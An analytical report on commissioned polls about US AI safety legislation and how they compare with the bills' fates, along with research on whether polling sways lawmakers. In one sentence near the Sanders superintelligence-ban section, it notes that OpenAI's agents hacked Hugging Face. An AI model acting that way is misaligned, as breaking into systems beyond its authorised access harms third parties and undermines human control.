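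Newsom conceded much to the bill's supporters. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and rejected the view that California should leave national security risks to others. On the same day, he announced that academics including Fei-Fei Li, a critic of the bill, would help the state develop guardrails for AI.

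### Competing explanations for the veto

The best-supported explanation for Newsom's decision is his concern for California's AI industry, which he expressed before he decided. People with very different views of him agree. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed the bill, told the Los Angeles Times that the governor was mindful of how much tech contributed to the state's jobs, budget and social programs. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Labor Federation and is much more critical of him, said his favorite word was "innovation".

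Others put the veto down to lobbying. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, blamed the power of the "deep pocketed tech industry". The journalist Kelsey Piper went further and called Newsom a governor "in the pocket of lobbyists". The industry certainly had access to him:

- Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2024, though this covered dozens of policies besides SB 1047.
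- More than half a dozen tech executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 attempt to recall him.
- The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney to lobby him for a veto. Kinney's birthday dinner had caused Newsom a scandal when he attended it in breach of the state's COVID rules.

None of this shows that lobbying changed his decision, since a governor who already cared about the industry might have vetoed the bill anyway. Newsom also didn't always do what tech companies wanted. That same year he signed a law restricting addictive social media feeds for children, over the objections of trade groups representing Meta and other large companies. Supporters of SB 1047 also did plenty of lobbying. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that more than a hundred Hollywood stars had backed it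 the week before.

Members of Congress may have influenced Newsom more than any single company did. Eight House Democrats from California asked him to veto the bill on August 15, and Nancy Pelosi criticised it the next day. The American Prospect noted that this appeared to be the first time in her decades in Congress that Pelosi had opposed a state bill by a fellow Democrat. Support from senior Democrats must have helped Newsom, who was about to reject a bill that his own party had passed by large majorities. No one has produced evidence that their opposition decided the outcome.

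Ambition may also explain the veto. KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) reported that some people wondered whether Newsom, a likely future presidential candidate, wanted to avoid making enemies among those profiting from AI. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, said that a politician at Newsom's level has to think about how people will judge him in five or ten years. But ambition could equally have been a reason to sign, since the YouGov poll suggested that voters across the country liked the bill. An ambitious governor would have preferred the veto only if he expected donors to remember it longer than voters did, which would have been reasonable given how little voters cared about AI in 2024.

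Kousser's main explanation was that many people in Sacramento, himself included, couldn't predict how the bill would affect the AI industry. When so many companies were warning that the bill was dangerous, a veto may have seemed safer. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Newsom gave more weight to the companies' warnings than to those of scientists like Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who thought doing nothing was dangerous.

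Finally, Newsom may have meant what he wrote, though few commentators believed so. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) pointed out that the governor had complained of a chilling effect in mid-September, then objected at the end of the month that the bill left out smaller models. Mowshowitz didn't think a broader bill would have had a better chance. He found only one person who took Newsom at least partly at his word, Dean Ball, AIPI's partner on the joint poll. Wiener complained that the governor's criticisms conflicted with each other, and that the governor's office hadn't raised any of them while there was still time to amend the bill.

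The contradiction is less complete than these critics suggest. Someone who wants to regulate the uses of AI can consistently think that a rule based on a model's size misses too much that is dangerous and covers too much that is harmless. But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* described as a transparency law for large model developers. Since he accepted a law that singled out the biggest companies, the size threshold probably wasn't why he vetoed SB 1047. The burden on the industry seems a likelier reason.

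### How much room this leaves for the polls

These explanations are compatible, and most of them would leave the polls some influence. Supporters can argue that the polls made the bill harder to defeat. The polls got into the press, including Politico's newsletter and Brice's story on the veto, which cited nearly 80% support for the bill among voters nationally. They gave legislators who backed the bill evidence of public support to cite when Pelosi and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it. They may also help explain why Newsom took until almost the last day to decide, and why he promised so much in a message rejecting the bill. If he had believed that voters shared the Chamber's view, he could have just said that the bill was bad for jobs.

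Perhaps the best evidence for this view is that the Chamber's lobbyists, who know Sacramento well, thought it worthwhile to put an unfavorable poll in front of legislators in the final week. They may only have wanted to counter AIPI's numbers, but that would suggest they thought those numbers might have an effect.

But nearly everything the polls might explain has another explanation at least as good. Newsom had heard from Nobel-level scientists, Hollywood unions and his own party's legislators that AI needed guardrails, so he had reasons for his concessions apart from the polls. The polls also got less press coverage than their sponsors might have hoped. In its long account of Newsom's deliberations, the Los Angeles Times described the public as "torn" on AI and cited a national Pew survey from the year before, but didn't mention any of the polls on the bill.

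Newsom had also resisted similar appeals before. In 2023 he vetoed a bill backed by the Teamsters union that would have required a human operator in large driverless trucks, and he vetoed a second attempt the day before he rejected SB 1047. The Teamsters said that the "vast majority of Californians" were on their side. Such claims don't seem to have influenced him much when a technology industry opposed the bill.

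The Legislature didn't try to override the veto. An override takes two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had received 30 votes in the Senate but was six short of that threshold in the Assembly. California's lawmakers haven't overridden a governor in more than four decades, so their inaction is weak evidence about the effect of these polls. Still, the sponsors' polls hadn't created enough public pressure to make legislators break with that habit.

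A single veto can't settle whether the polls had an effect, because an effect can be real and still too small to change the result. Suppose that Newsom had an 80% chance of vetoing the bill without the polls, and that the polls, if they worked at all, would have cut this to 65%. That would be a large effect for a few surveys, and yet a veto would remain the likely outcome. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the polls worked and that they didn't should then update on the veto as follows:

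P(no effect | veto) = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.65) ≈ 0.55

The veto would raise this person's confidence that the polls had no effect only from 50% to 55%. The 80% and 65% are invented, but similar numbers would give a similar answer. If Newsom had signed the bill, his decision would have been nearly as hard to interpret, because the sponsors would have credited their polls and the scientists and actors would have had just as good a claim to the credit. To measure the effect, researchers would need many comparable decisions, or an experiment in which they randomly chose which legislators received the poll results.

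## Polls on later bills, and what became of the bills

Lawmakers have decided on several similar measures since the veto of SB 1047, so each measure's polling can be compared with its outcome. Advocates published polls about New York's frontier safety bill and a federal plan to block state AI laws, and an AI developer paid for a poll in Massachusetts. Polling played little visible part in the passage of similar laws in California and Illinois.

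### New York's RAISE Act

New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have made the largest AI developers follow published safety protocols, report serious incidents to the Attorney General and hold back any model they found dangerous. On June 9, 2025, days before the Legislature passed the bill, the news site Empire Report published *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act*, an article by Matthew Shelter, head of the polling firm Beacon Research. He reported that 84% of the 1,002 registered voters his firm interviewed online in May supported the bill and 8% opposed it.

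The article ends with the words "sponsored content", so somebody presumably paid to place it, but it doesn't name the poll's client. Shelter told legislators directly that voters would reward them for supporting the bill. Many legislators probably knew his work, because he had long polled for the Assembly Democrats' campaign committee.

Shelter didn't print the question, but his description of the bill closely resembles the one-sided text that SB 1047's sponsors had used, including the references to the power grid and "reasonable safeguards". That text had drawn nearly 80% support both times, so 84% isn't surprising if Beacon's respondents read something similar.

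The article's figures by race look odd. Shelter reported support of 90% among white voters, 97% among Black voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. If those groups made up about 60%, 14% and 15% of the sample, support among everyone else must have been only about 42% for the total to be 84%. That is possible, but a misprint seems more likely, and nobody outside the firm can tell without published crosstabs.

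The poll also found that 64% of voters would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported the RAISE Act, and 4% less likely. In AIPI's July 2024 survey on SB 1047, the comparable figures were 38% and 16%. AIPI's respondents had read both sides' arguments before answering, which may account for much of the gap. The 64% figure probably overstates the share of New York voters who would choose a legislator partly on this basis.

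After the bill passed, supporters used the poll to lobby Governor Kathy Hochul. The petition *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act* said that 84% of New Yorkers supported "the bill's goals", a more careful claim than Shelter's own. In December, a group of parents who also supported the bill wrote to Hochul, calling it the "bare minimum the public expects" but citing no survey. Their letter was published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies.

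Hochul signed the bill on December 19, on terms very different from those the Legislature had passed. New York governors can negotiate changes that the Legislature enacts the following year. People who had seen Hochul's opening proposal said it replaced the original text with wording almost identical to SB 53, which California had just enacted (Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025).

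The bill's authors won some of it back. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the compromise:

- Companies must report a safety incident within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days, and must do so when they reasonably believe that one has occurred.
- They must describe in detail how they will "handle" risks. Hochul's version had asked how they would "approach" them.
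- A new state office oversees the law, with broader authority than its Californian counterpart.
- A company's revenue determines whether the law applies to it. The authors had wanted to use the cost of computing, which would also have covered well-funded startups and some Chinese developers.
- The ban on releasing unsafe models is gone.

The last change matters most for judging the poll. Shelter had described a bill that required companies to deal with any serious threat they found or face the Attorney General. The rule against releasing unsafe models, which was dropped despite 84% support, was the strongest form of that duty and the part of the bill that voters could most easily understand.

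Industry lobbying and California's SB 53 explain the rewrite better than public opinion does. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* reported that technology lobbyists had argued for matching California's law so that companies would face uniform rules. Hochul made a similar argument when she signed the bill, calling the result a "unified benchmark". The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) thanked her for aligning the bill with California's law. In their announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), Gounardes and Bores cited expert warnings and their victory over lobbyists, but no poll.

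Polling may still have helped to prevent a veto. Hochul signed the bill a week after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, and if she had thought voters were indifferent, she could have used the order as an excuse to veto it. But she was a Democrat facing an election in 2026, so defying Trump probably appealed to her anyway.

### California's SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a working group to advise on frontier AI. Its leaders were the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. They published their final report in June 2025, and Scott Wiener based SB 53 on it. The bill required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protected whistleblowers.

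The staff analysis for a September hearing of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) says that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations" and is much narrower than its predecessor. It also says that, to satisfy opponents, lawmakers dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the annual revenue at which the full duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, although most respondents to AIPI's early August 2024 poll had wanted them covered.

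The Senate passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37–0, and Newsom signed the final one. While the bill awaited his decision, Wiener's office collected endorsements in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. It quotes researchers, startup founders and advocates, and repeatedly mentions the governor's working group, but cites no polls. A year earlier, Wiener's office had cited polls in support of SB 1047. Wiener may have concluded that Newsom would find it harder to reject his own experts' advice than a survey, or he may have thought polls unnecessary for a bill that fewer companies opposed.

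### The federal plan to bar state AI laws

While New York and California were working on these bills, Congress considered overriding them with federal law, which is called preemption. On May 22, 2025, the House narrowly passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years.

A week later Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of technology, released a survey of 1,022 voters conducted with Echelon Insights. The firm was a shrewd choice while Republicans controlled the Senate, because its co-founder, Kristen Soltis Anderson, is a well-known Republican pollster. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reports the results, and three of the questions show how much the wording mattered.

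| What respondents heard | All voters against the ban | Republicans against the ban |
|---|---|---|
| The budget bill would preempt state AI regulation for ten years | 59% | 50% |
| Congress should not prohibit state AI and tech rules, because that could weaken protections for children | 70% | 68% |
| AI is exciting but risky, and "we shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade" | 81% | 78% |

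Opposition grew as the questions included more of the client's argument, and it grew fastest among Republicans. The 59% figure is the best of the three estimates, but it may be a little high if respondents had already answered the survey's questions about sexualized AI content and children, which worried 93% of them. Common Sense included the 59% in its release, whose title calls the opposition strong and bipartisan. That description is fair, given the 50% to 31% split among Republicans.

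On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Public opinion alone can't explain such a lopsided vote, since almost a third of Republican voters supported the ban. State attorneys general and Republican governors had also objected to it, and a compromise between two Republican senators had collapsed the night before. After that, few senators had any reason to go on record defending it. The vote matched the poll's result, but the poll was one of many pressures, and it was more about children's safety than catastrophes.

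As the fight over preemption continued, Demand Progress, a progressive group that had campaigned against the ban, surveyed 1,700 registered voters in September 2025. Its *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports that 79% wanted companies to prove that their systems were safe before releasing them, but only 57% wanted more government oversight if it meant slower progress. The questions differ in other ways too, but the 22-point drop fits the general pattern that support falls when a question mentions a drawback.

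In December the group polled Democratic voters about members of Congress from their party who might support a new ban. Common Dreams (2025), a progressive news site, reported that 61% would be less likely to support a member who did so, while 15% would be more likely. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, still avoided taking a position. Later that month Trump tried to override state laws by executive order, so there was no vote in Congress for a poll to influence.

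### Massachusetts and Illinois

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and would have to obey the proposed Massachusetts law, paid the MassINC Polling Group to ask 1,264 registered voters in the state about the proposal between June 23 and July 1, 2026. MassINC's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* reports that 75% supported the package of rules before the Legislature and 13% opposed it.

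MassINC did careful work by the standards of these polls. It drew its sample from the voter file, contacted people by phone, text and online, named Anthropic as the sponsor, and published its toplines and crosstabs. The poll's margin of error of ±3.7 points accounts for weighting and implies a design effect of about 1.8, similar to AP-NORC's. The design effect is partly due to MassINC interviewing extra Black, Latino and Asian American voters so that each group had at least 150 respondents.

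The questions favored the bill more than the sampling did. When asked whether unregulated AI was likely to enable weapons of mass destruction or large cyberattacks, 82% of respondents said yes. The poll also asked about nine of the proposed rules, and at least 77% supported each one. GBH, the public broadcaster in Boston, reported average support of 56% for the nine rules, apparently because it counted only strong supporters. Seventy percent of respondents wanted Massachusetts to act, and 15% wanted it to wait for other states.

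Anthropic's interest in the result is less obvious than the California Chamber's had been. The law would impose costs on Anthropic and its competitors, but a company that already does much of the required testing might comply more cheaply than the others. Anthropic may also want the rules for its stated reason, that states should act while there is no federal standard. Voters who hear that an AI company supports regulation of AI may infer that the regulation is reasonable, or that it is weak. In 2024 Anthropic had asked California to narrow SB 1047, but by August 2026 it was calling the Massachusetts proposal the country's "clearest and strongest AI legislation", according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*.

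MassINC released the poll on July 20, three days before the scheduled debate in the state Senate. The safety rules were part of a $575 million economic development package that a Senate committee had approved 16–0 on July 16. During the debate, senators made the AI section much stronger with Amendment 471. The amendment, summarized in the Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026), added independent compliance audits and a requirement that outside experts test large developers' models for catastrophic risks every four months. No other state requires such frequent tests. The results would be public, but the state couldn't use them to stop a model's development.

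The timing is consistent with the poll having had some effect, and this is the only case here in which a legislature strengthened a bill just after a favorable poll. But MassINC's summary of the nine rules covers reporting, internal checks, disclosure and fines, not regular outside testing. If the poll encouraged senators, it did so by reassuring them in general. The vote on the final package doesn't show their views on AI, because the package also covered housing, e-bikes, cryptocurrency kiosks and happy hours.

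The bill has since stalled. The House had passed its own version 148–2 on July 8 without any frontier AI rules, and negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to reconcile the texts since July 30. The talks were still going on as of December 3, according to Mendelsohn (2026), *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*. The bill will die if the chambers don't agree by January 5, 2027. OpenAI opposes the tests every four months, which it says would delay useful cybersecurity models, and Governor Maura Healey left AI safeguards out of her original proposal. But the AI rules may not be the obstacle, since twelve bills were stuck in similar talks and the House's chief budget negotiator said lawmakers might not finish them all.

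Illinois got further, apparently without a published poll on its bill. The House passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act unanimously, the Senate passed it nearly unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). It was the first American law to require annual third-party audits of the largest developers. SB 1047 had included this requirement, and California's lawmakers later cut it from SB 53.

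*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is good enough. OpenAI recommended the Illinois law to other states as a model. OpenAI's head of state policy compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts tests to taking the engine apart.

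### Polls aimed at particular politicians

Most polls on SB 1047 measured statewide opinion, but some advocates now commission polls of the people who can vote a particular politician out of office.

In May 2026 the Tech Oversight Project published a survey of 866 likely voters in California's 23rd congressional district, which Republican Jay Obernolte represents. Public Policy Polling had conducted it over two days. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) gives results on three parts of what it calls his AI agenda:

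| Position attributed to Obernolte | Oppose it | Less likely to support a candidate who backs it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening California's laws on catastrophic AI risk | 56% | 43% |
| Weakening California's chatbot laws | 58% | 53% |
| Speeding up data center permits by bypassing local input | 60% | 56% |

Words like "weaken" and "bypassing" presuppose the client's view. Obernolte would presumably say that he wants one national standard, and a question using that phrase would have got a different answer. The differences between the rows are more informative, since the client had no obvious reason to want them. Opposition was about equally common on all three subjects, but voters were least inclined to punish a candidate over catastrophic risk, which is discouraging for advocates of frontier safety laws given that the poll's wording favored them.

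In early 2026, AIPI surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts and 3,969 in eight states that it described as having competitive Senate races. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports that 81% of each group preferred regulatory guardrails on AI, while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states preferred no regulation. "Guardrails" could mean nearly anything, and few people want any industry to have no rules, so the question would do little to help a member of Congress decide on an actual bill.

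The pooled result is also much more precise than the result for any one district. The survey averaged 283 people per district. With the design effect of about 1.7 implied by AIPI's reported margin, the margin of error for a single district is roughly ±8 points. When the pooled majority is as large as 81%, that is precise enough to show that every district probably has a majority too, but not for a representative to learn how their voters differ from the next district's.

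Another recent poll came out before the bill's text was available. On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced that they would introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The following week, the progressive firm Data for Progress published a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams reported that 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, with support at 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans.

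The joint poll on SB 1047 had also found 25% opposed, with 62% in favor. The new proposal would halt the industry's most advanced work, whereas SB 1047 mostly required safety plans and audits, so the new proposal should have met far more opposition. This may be partly because the public had become more worried by September 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. But the similar numbers suggest that many respondents were expressing a general wish for someone to control AI, and would have supported almost any measure that promised to. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described the bill's level of support as unclear even after the announcement.

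### ITIF's critique and the industry's own polls

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that usually opposes strict technology regulation, published the most detailed public attack on one of these newer polls. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticizes *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck by the Democratic firm Blue Rose Research. It calls the deck a "Democratic Party messaging document" and objects to its questions, its choice of headline numbers and an advertisement Blue Rose tested. The deck covers jobs and the cost of living, not a frontier safety bill, but ITIF's complaints apply to advocacy polling in general.

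The advertisement is ITIF's best example. Its script says that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years, and ITIF is right that mainstream economic research offered no basis for the figure. Blue Rose used the script as an example of the videos it tests, in a section on how much each of more than a thousand videos increased support for Democrats. Campaigns routinely test messages like this, but AAPOR's standards on false statements also apply to message tests.

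ITIF's criticism of the questions is weaker. It complains that Blue Rose made people choose between helping workers who lose jobs to AI, which 58% chose, and giving incentives to technology companies, which 20% chose. ITIF quotes the second option as if it offered only profits and lost jobs, leaving out the claim that the incentives would help America "outcompete the rest of the world in developing AI". Both options therefore had a benefit and a cost. The question still leaned toward the workers, but less than ITIF's version suggests.

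The deck also doesn't support the charge that Blue Rose primed respondents with talk of a rigged economy before asking about AI. The question about whether America is "rigged for the elite" came from a December 2025 survey, and the AI questions came from separate surveys in January and March 2026. The "rigged" question also offered the opposite view, that things are mostly fair. ITIF has a stronger case that Blue Rose conflated two different worries. According to the deck, voters see AI and the cost of living as "one unified threat", but it includes no question about whether they do.

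ITIF also accused Blue Rose of burying its finding that 44% of Americans were optimistic about AI's future and 41% pessimistic. Blue Rose put that result on the same slide as the alarming one ITIF contrasts it with, and wrote in the heading that Americans aren't wholly against AI. It doesn't appear to have replied publicly. In the same deck, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other over the year. That low ranking ought to worry supporters of safety bills more than it should worry ITIF. Blue Rose told readers that conversations about "policy specifics, timelines, regulation" missed the point for voters.

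Three weeks before this critique, ITIF had published its own commissioned poll, for which Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of AI. The pollster's memo had a heading about the public demanding human control of AI and opposing warrantless surveillance, but ITIF titled its publication *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Both the heading and the title may be accurate, but ITIF led with the finding about companies' freedom to decide, the kind of editorial choice it later criticised in Blue Rose's work.

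Other industry groups have asked about more attractive subjects than safety rules. In 2024 Tech:NYC published *Two Out of Three New Yorkers Support Empire AI Project*, a poll of 1,008 New York voters, in Empire Report, which later carried Shelter's article. In the poll, 67% supported building a state AI research center in Buffalo and 16% opposed it. To try to stop the RAISE Act the next year, the industry relied on lobbyists and a campaign by an AI super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money.

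### Whether high support predicted the outcome

| Measure | Best-known commissioned result | What happened | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | 62% for, 25% against (joint poll) | Vetoed, September 2024 | Weakened before passage |
| Federal ban on state AI laws | 59% against | Removed by the Senate, July 2025 | n/a |
| SB 53, California | None cited by Wiener's office | Signed, September 2025 | Narrowed before passage |
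| RAISE Act, New York | 84% for, 8% against | Signed, December 2025 | Largely replaced with SB 53's wording |
| AI Safety Measures Act, Illinois | None apparent | Signed, July 2026 | Went beyond SB 53 by requiring audits |
| Economic development bill, Massachusetts | 75% for, 13% against | In negotiations, December 2026 | Strengthened in the Senate; absent from the House version |

High support did not predict passage. A bill with 62% support was vetoed, one with 75% has stalled, and two became law without a prominent poll. The percentages couldn't have predicted much, because a clear majority in every poll sided with the client. Politicians therefore can't use the polls to tell which bills voters would care about losing.

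Poll support was also a poor guide to the strength of the final text. The RAISE Act had the most favorable poll but lost its central prohibition. The states' laws resemble each other much more than their polls do. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the two states' laws as overwhelmingly similar, and Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois based its own on both. Each legislature seems to have started from a law that another state had already enacted and that large developers could accept, then added a little.

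This comparison may somewhat understate the polls' effect. Advocates have the most reason to pay for a poll when they expect a close fight, and they had little reason to in Illinois, where legislators were nearly unanimous. Bills with polls would then do worse than bills without them even if every poll helped a little. Six measures are too few to correct for this difference.

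## Experiments on whether polling changes lawmakers' votes

An experiment could avoid the bias from advocates choosing which bills to poll on. If researchers randomly choose which lawmakers receive a poll, then lobbying, party pressure and the bill's merits should affect those who receive it and those who don't about equally.

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on an AI safety bill. Political scientists have run a few on other subjects, with conflicting results. In one, legislators who received a poll of their own districts voted more as their constituents wanted. In another, about nine in ten legislators never looked at the data, and those who did were no better informed afterwards.

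### A poll sent to half a legislature

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislators met in a special session to consider the governor's spending proposals, which included a one-time tax rebate. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were much more likely than the others to vote in line with constituent opinion.

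The district results were fairly rough. New Mexico has 70 House districts, so the survey averaged about 150 people in each, which gives a margin of error of about ±8 points. An estimate for a single toss-up district from AIPI's 2026 survey would have been at least as precise. If legislators responded to estimates this rough, imprecision probably isn't what limits the influence of polls on AI bills.

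A bigger concern is the number of legislators. Researchers usually want an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose that a share *p* of legislators would vote yes without the poll, and that researchers compare groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ legislators. The smallest effect they can reliably detect is about:

2.8 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the usual margin of error, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. New Mexico has 112 legislators. With *p* at 50% and 56 legislators in each group, the formula gives 26 percentage points, so Butler and Nickerson could reliably detect only a very large effect. Small experiments that do find an effect also tend to exaggerate it, because a smaller estimate wouldn't have been statistically significant. The true effect in New Mexico may therefore have been well below their estimate.

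Later analyses of the same data show how little an experiment in one legislature can reveal. Alexander Coppock reanalysed the experiment in 2014, allowing for the possibility that legislators passed the results on to colleagues with similar views. He concluded that the total effect was nearly twice as large as the original estimate, but a coding error had made all the legislators appear equally similar in ideology. His correction in *Information Spillovers* (2017) put the direct effect of receiving the results at −25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −62.5 to +17.5. The negative estimate means that the results seem to have reduced votes for the bill. He estimated the indirect effect, through colleagues, at −15 points, with an interval from −32.5 to +20.

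Both intervals include zero. They don't refute Butler and Nickerson, because they come from a more demanding analysis than the original, which only had to compare the two groups. Still, the best evidence that polls change votes comes from one small legislature and one set of proposals.

### Data that legislators had to look up

For *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials* (2020), Kalla and Porter invited 2,346 state legislators to visit a website with estimates of their constituents' opinions on prominent national issues. Only 11% of the legislators looked at the data in the first experiment, and 2.3% did in the second.

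*Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla, 2018), a dissertation with a longer account of the first experiment, describes three rounds of emails and one of phone calls inviting legislators to take part. The messages explained that the data came from a large survey with funding from the National Science Foundation, and that the project had no link to a party or interest group. No legislator or aide wrote back to question its credibility, but only 14% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans logged in. Legislators from richer districts were more likely to do so.

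The website covered eight policies, including background checks for gun buyers, a higher minimum wage and repeal of the Affordable Care Act. Each legislator could see figures for four of them, which Kalla and Porter picked at random. Some legislators saw support in their own district, while others saw support only in their region of the country, a placebo that gives little information about any one district. Everyone in this comparison had logged in, so the district group wasn't simply more interested in public opinion.

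Weeks later, an academic with no apparent connection to the website asked the legislators to estimate support in their districts and say how they would vote on each policy.

| What legislators had seen on a policy | Average error in estimating district support | Would vote with a clear district majority |
|---|---|---|
| District figures | 17.5 points | 81% |
| Regional figures | 15.8 points | 83% |
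| Nothing | 17.9 points | 82% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Legislators who had seen the correct figure for their own district were still off by about 17 points on average.

The evidence for this result is limited because only 22% of the legislators who had logged in, about 57 people, answered the later survey, although each answered questions on eight policies. Kalla calculated that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point reduction in the average error, so it could easily have missed an improvement of three or four points. Some legislators may also have learned the figures and forgotten them by the time of the survey. The finding that legislators had little interest in the data is better supported, since it doesn't depend on who answered the survey.

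The legislators estimated opinion in their districts poorly, but their stated votes still matched a clear majority of their district about four times in five. Many were therefore already on the popular side of an issue, and a poll could have corrected their beliefs without changing their votes.

The two teams may have got different results because they tested different things. Butler and Nickerson sent legislators a single set of results just before a real vote on a one-time rebate, an issue that few legislators feel strongly about and that these legislators had probably not thought about for long. Kalla and Porter offered opinion data on eight familiar issues, mostly with no vote coming up, and then asked about hypothetical votes. A legislator who has campaigned on abortion or gun control for years has a record to defend and little reason to look up opinion data. Chance may also have contributed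 to the difference, because few legislators provided votes or survey answers in either study.

If familiarity and timing explain most of the difference, advocates of AI bills have some reason for hope. In 2024, most legislators were unfamiliar with SB 1047 and had to vote on it by the end of August.

### What politicians get wrong about their voters

A poll can inform lawmakers only if they don't already know what it found, and on many issues they don't. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, collected 3,765 surveys from state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014 and compared the politicians' guesses about opinion in their districts with estimates from large surveys of the public.

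The politicians knew fairly well which districts supported a policy more than others, but most of them overestimated how conservative their voters were. They underestimated support for background checks on gun sales by about 36 points. About 9% of people in the average district wanted to abolish all federal welfare programs, but politicians put the figure at 32%. Republicans were further off than Democrats, overestimating support for the conservative side by more than ten points on every issue in the 2014 survey. Politicians in closely contested districts made similar errors, so the threat of losing an election doesn't seem to make them better informed.

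Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians misjudge their voters because the ones they hear from are unrepresentative. In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their US House member to express an opinion. If this explanation is right, the errors could shrink or change direction as different groups become more active.

Congressional staff make similar mistakes. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed 101 senior aides in August 2016, most of them chiefs of staff or legislative directors. Although over 80% said that constituents' opinions or messages were extremely or very important to their advice, 91% underestimated support for background checks and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide. Errors also varied by party, with every Democratic aide underestimating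 support for repealing the Affordable Care Act and nearly every Republican aide overestimating it. Only 9.6% of the people invited took part, but they resembled senior aides in general fairly closely, except that they included too many Democrats.

Many aides seem to assume that voters agree with them. Government officials, lobbyists and media figures also think public opinion is closer to their own views than it is, according to research by Alexander Furnas summarised on a Niskanen Center podcast. A legislator who disliked SB 1047 may therefore have assumed that voters disliked it too.

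None of these researchers asked about AI. If the general pattern applied to SB 1047, legislators would have underestimated support for it and learned from the favorable polls. But Democrats, whose estimates were more accurate, held large majorities in both houses, and most of them voted for the bill anyway. AIPI could have tested whether legislators underestimated support by asking them to guess the poll result before showing it to them.

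### How lawmakers treat interested sources

Most congressional offices can't afford regular polls of their own districts. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues list interest groups' polls among the substitutes that staff use, along with letters, town halls, local news and community leaders. In follow-up interviews, aides said their offices generally log every call, letter and email. Aides often use the totals for and against a bill when advising the member how to vote. Staff who see an interest group's poll therefore usually also have a running count of messages from people who may live in the district.

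In an experiment by the same team, aides were more likely to regard a letter as representative of their constituents when it came from businesses than from ordinary constituents. Aides who had more contact with corporate and conservative groups were also worse at estimating public opinion, though this is only a correlation. If legislative staff in Sacramento behave the same way, letters from technology companies may have influenced their view of public opinion as much as any poll did.

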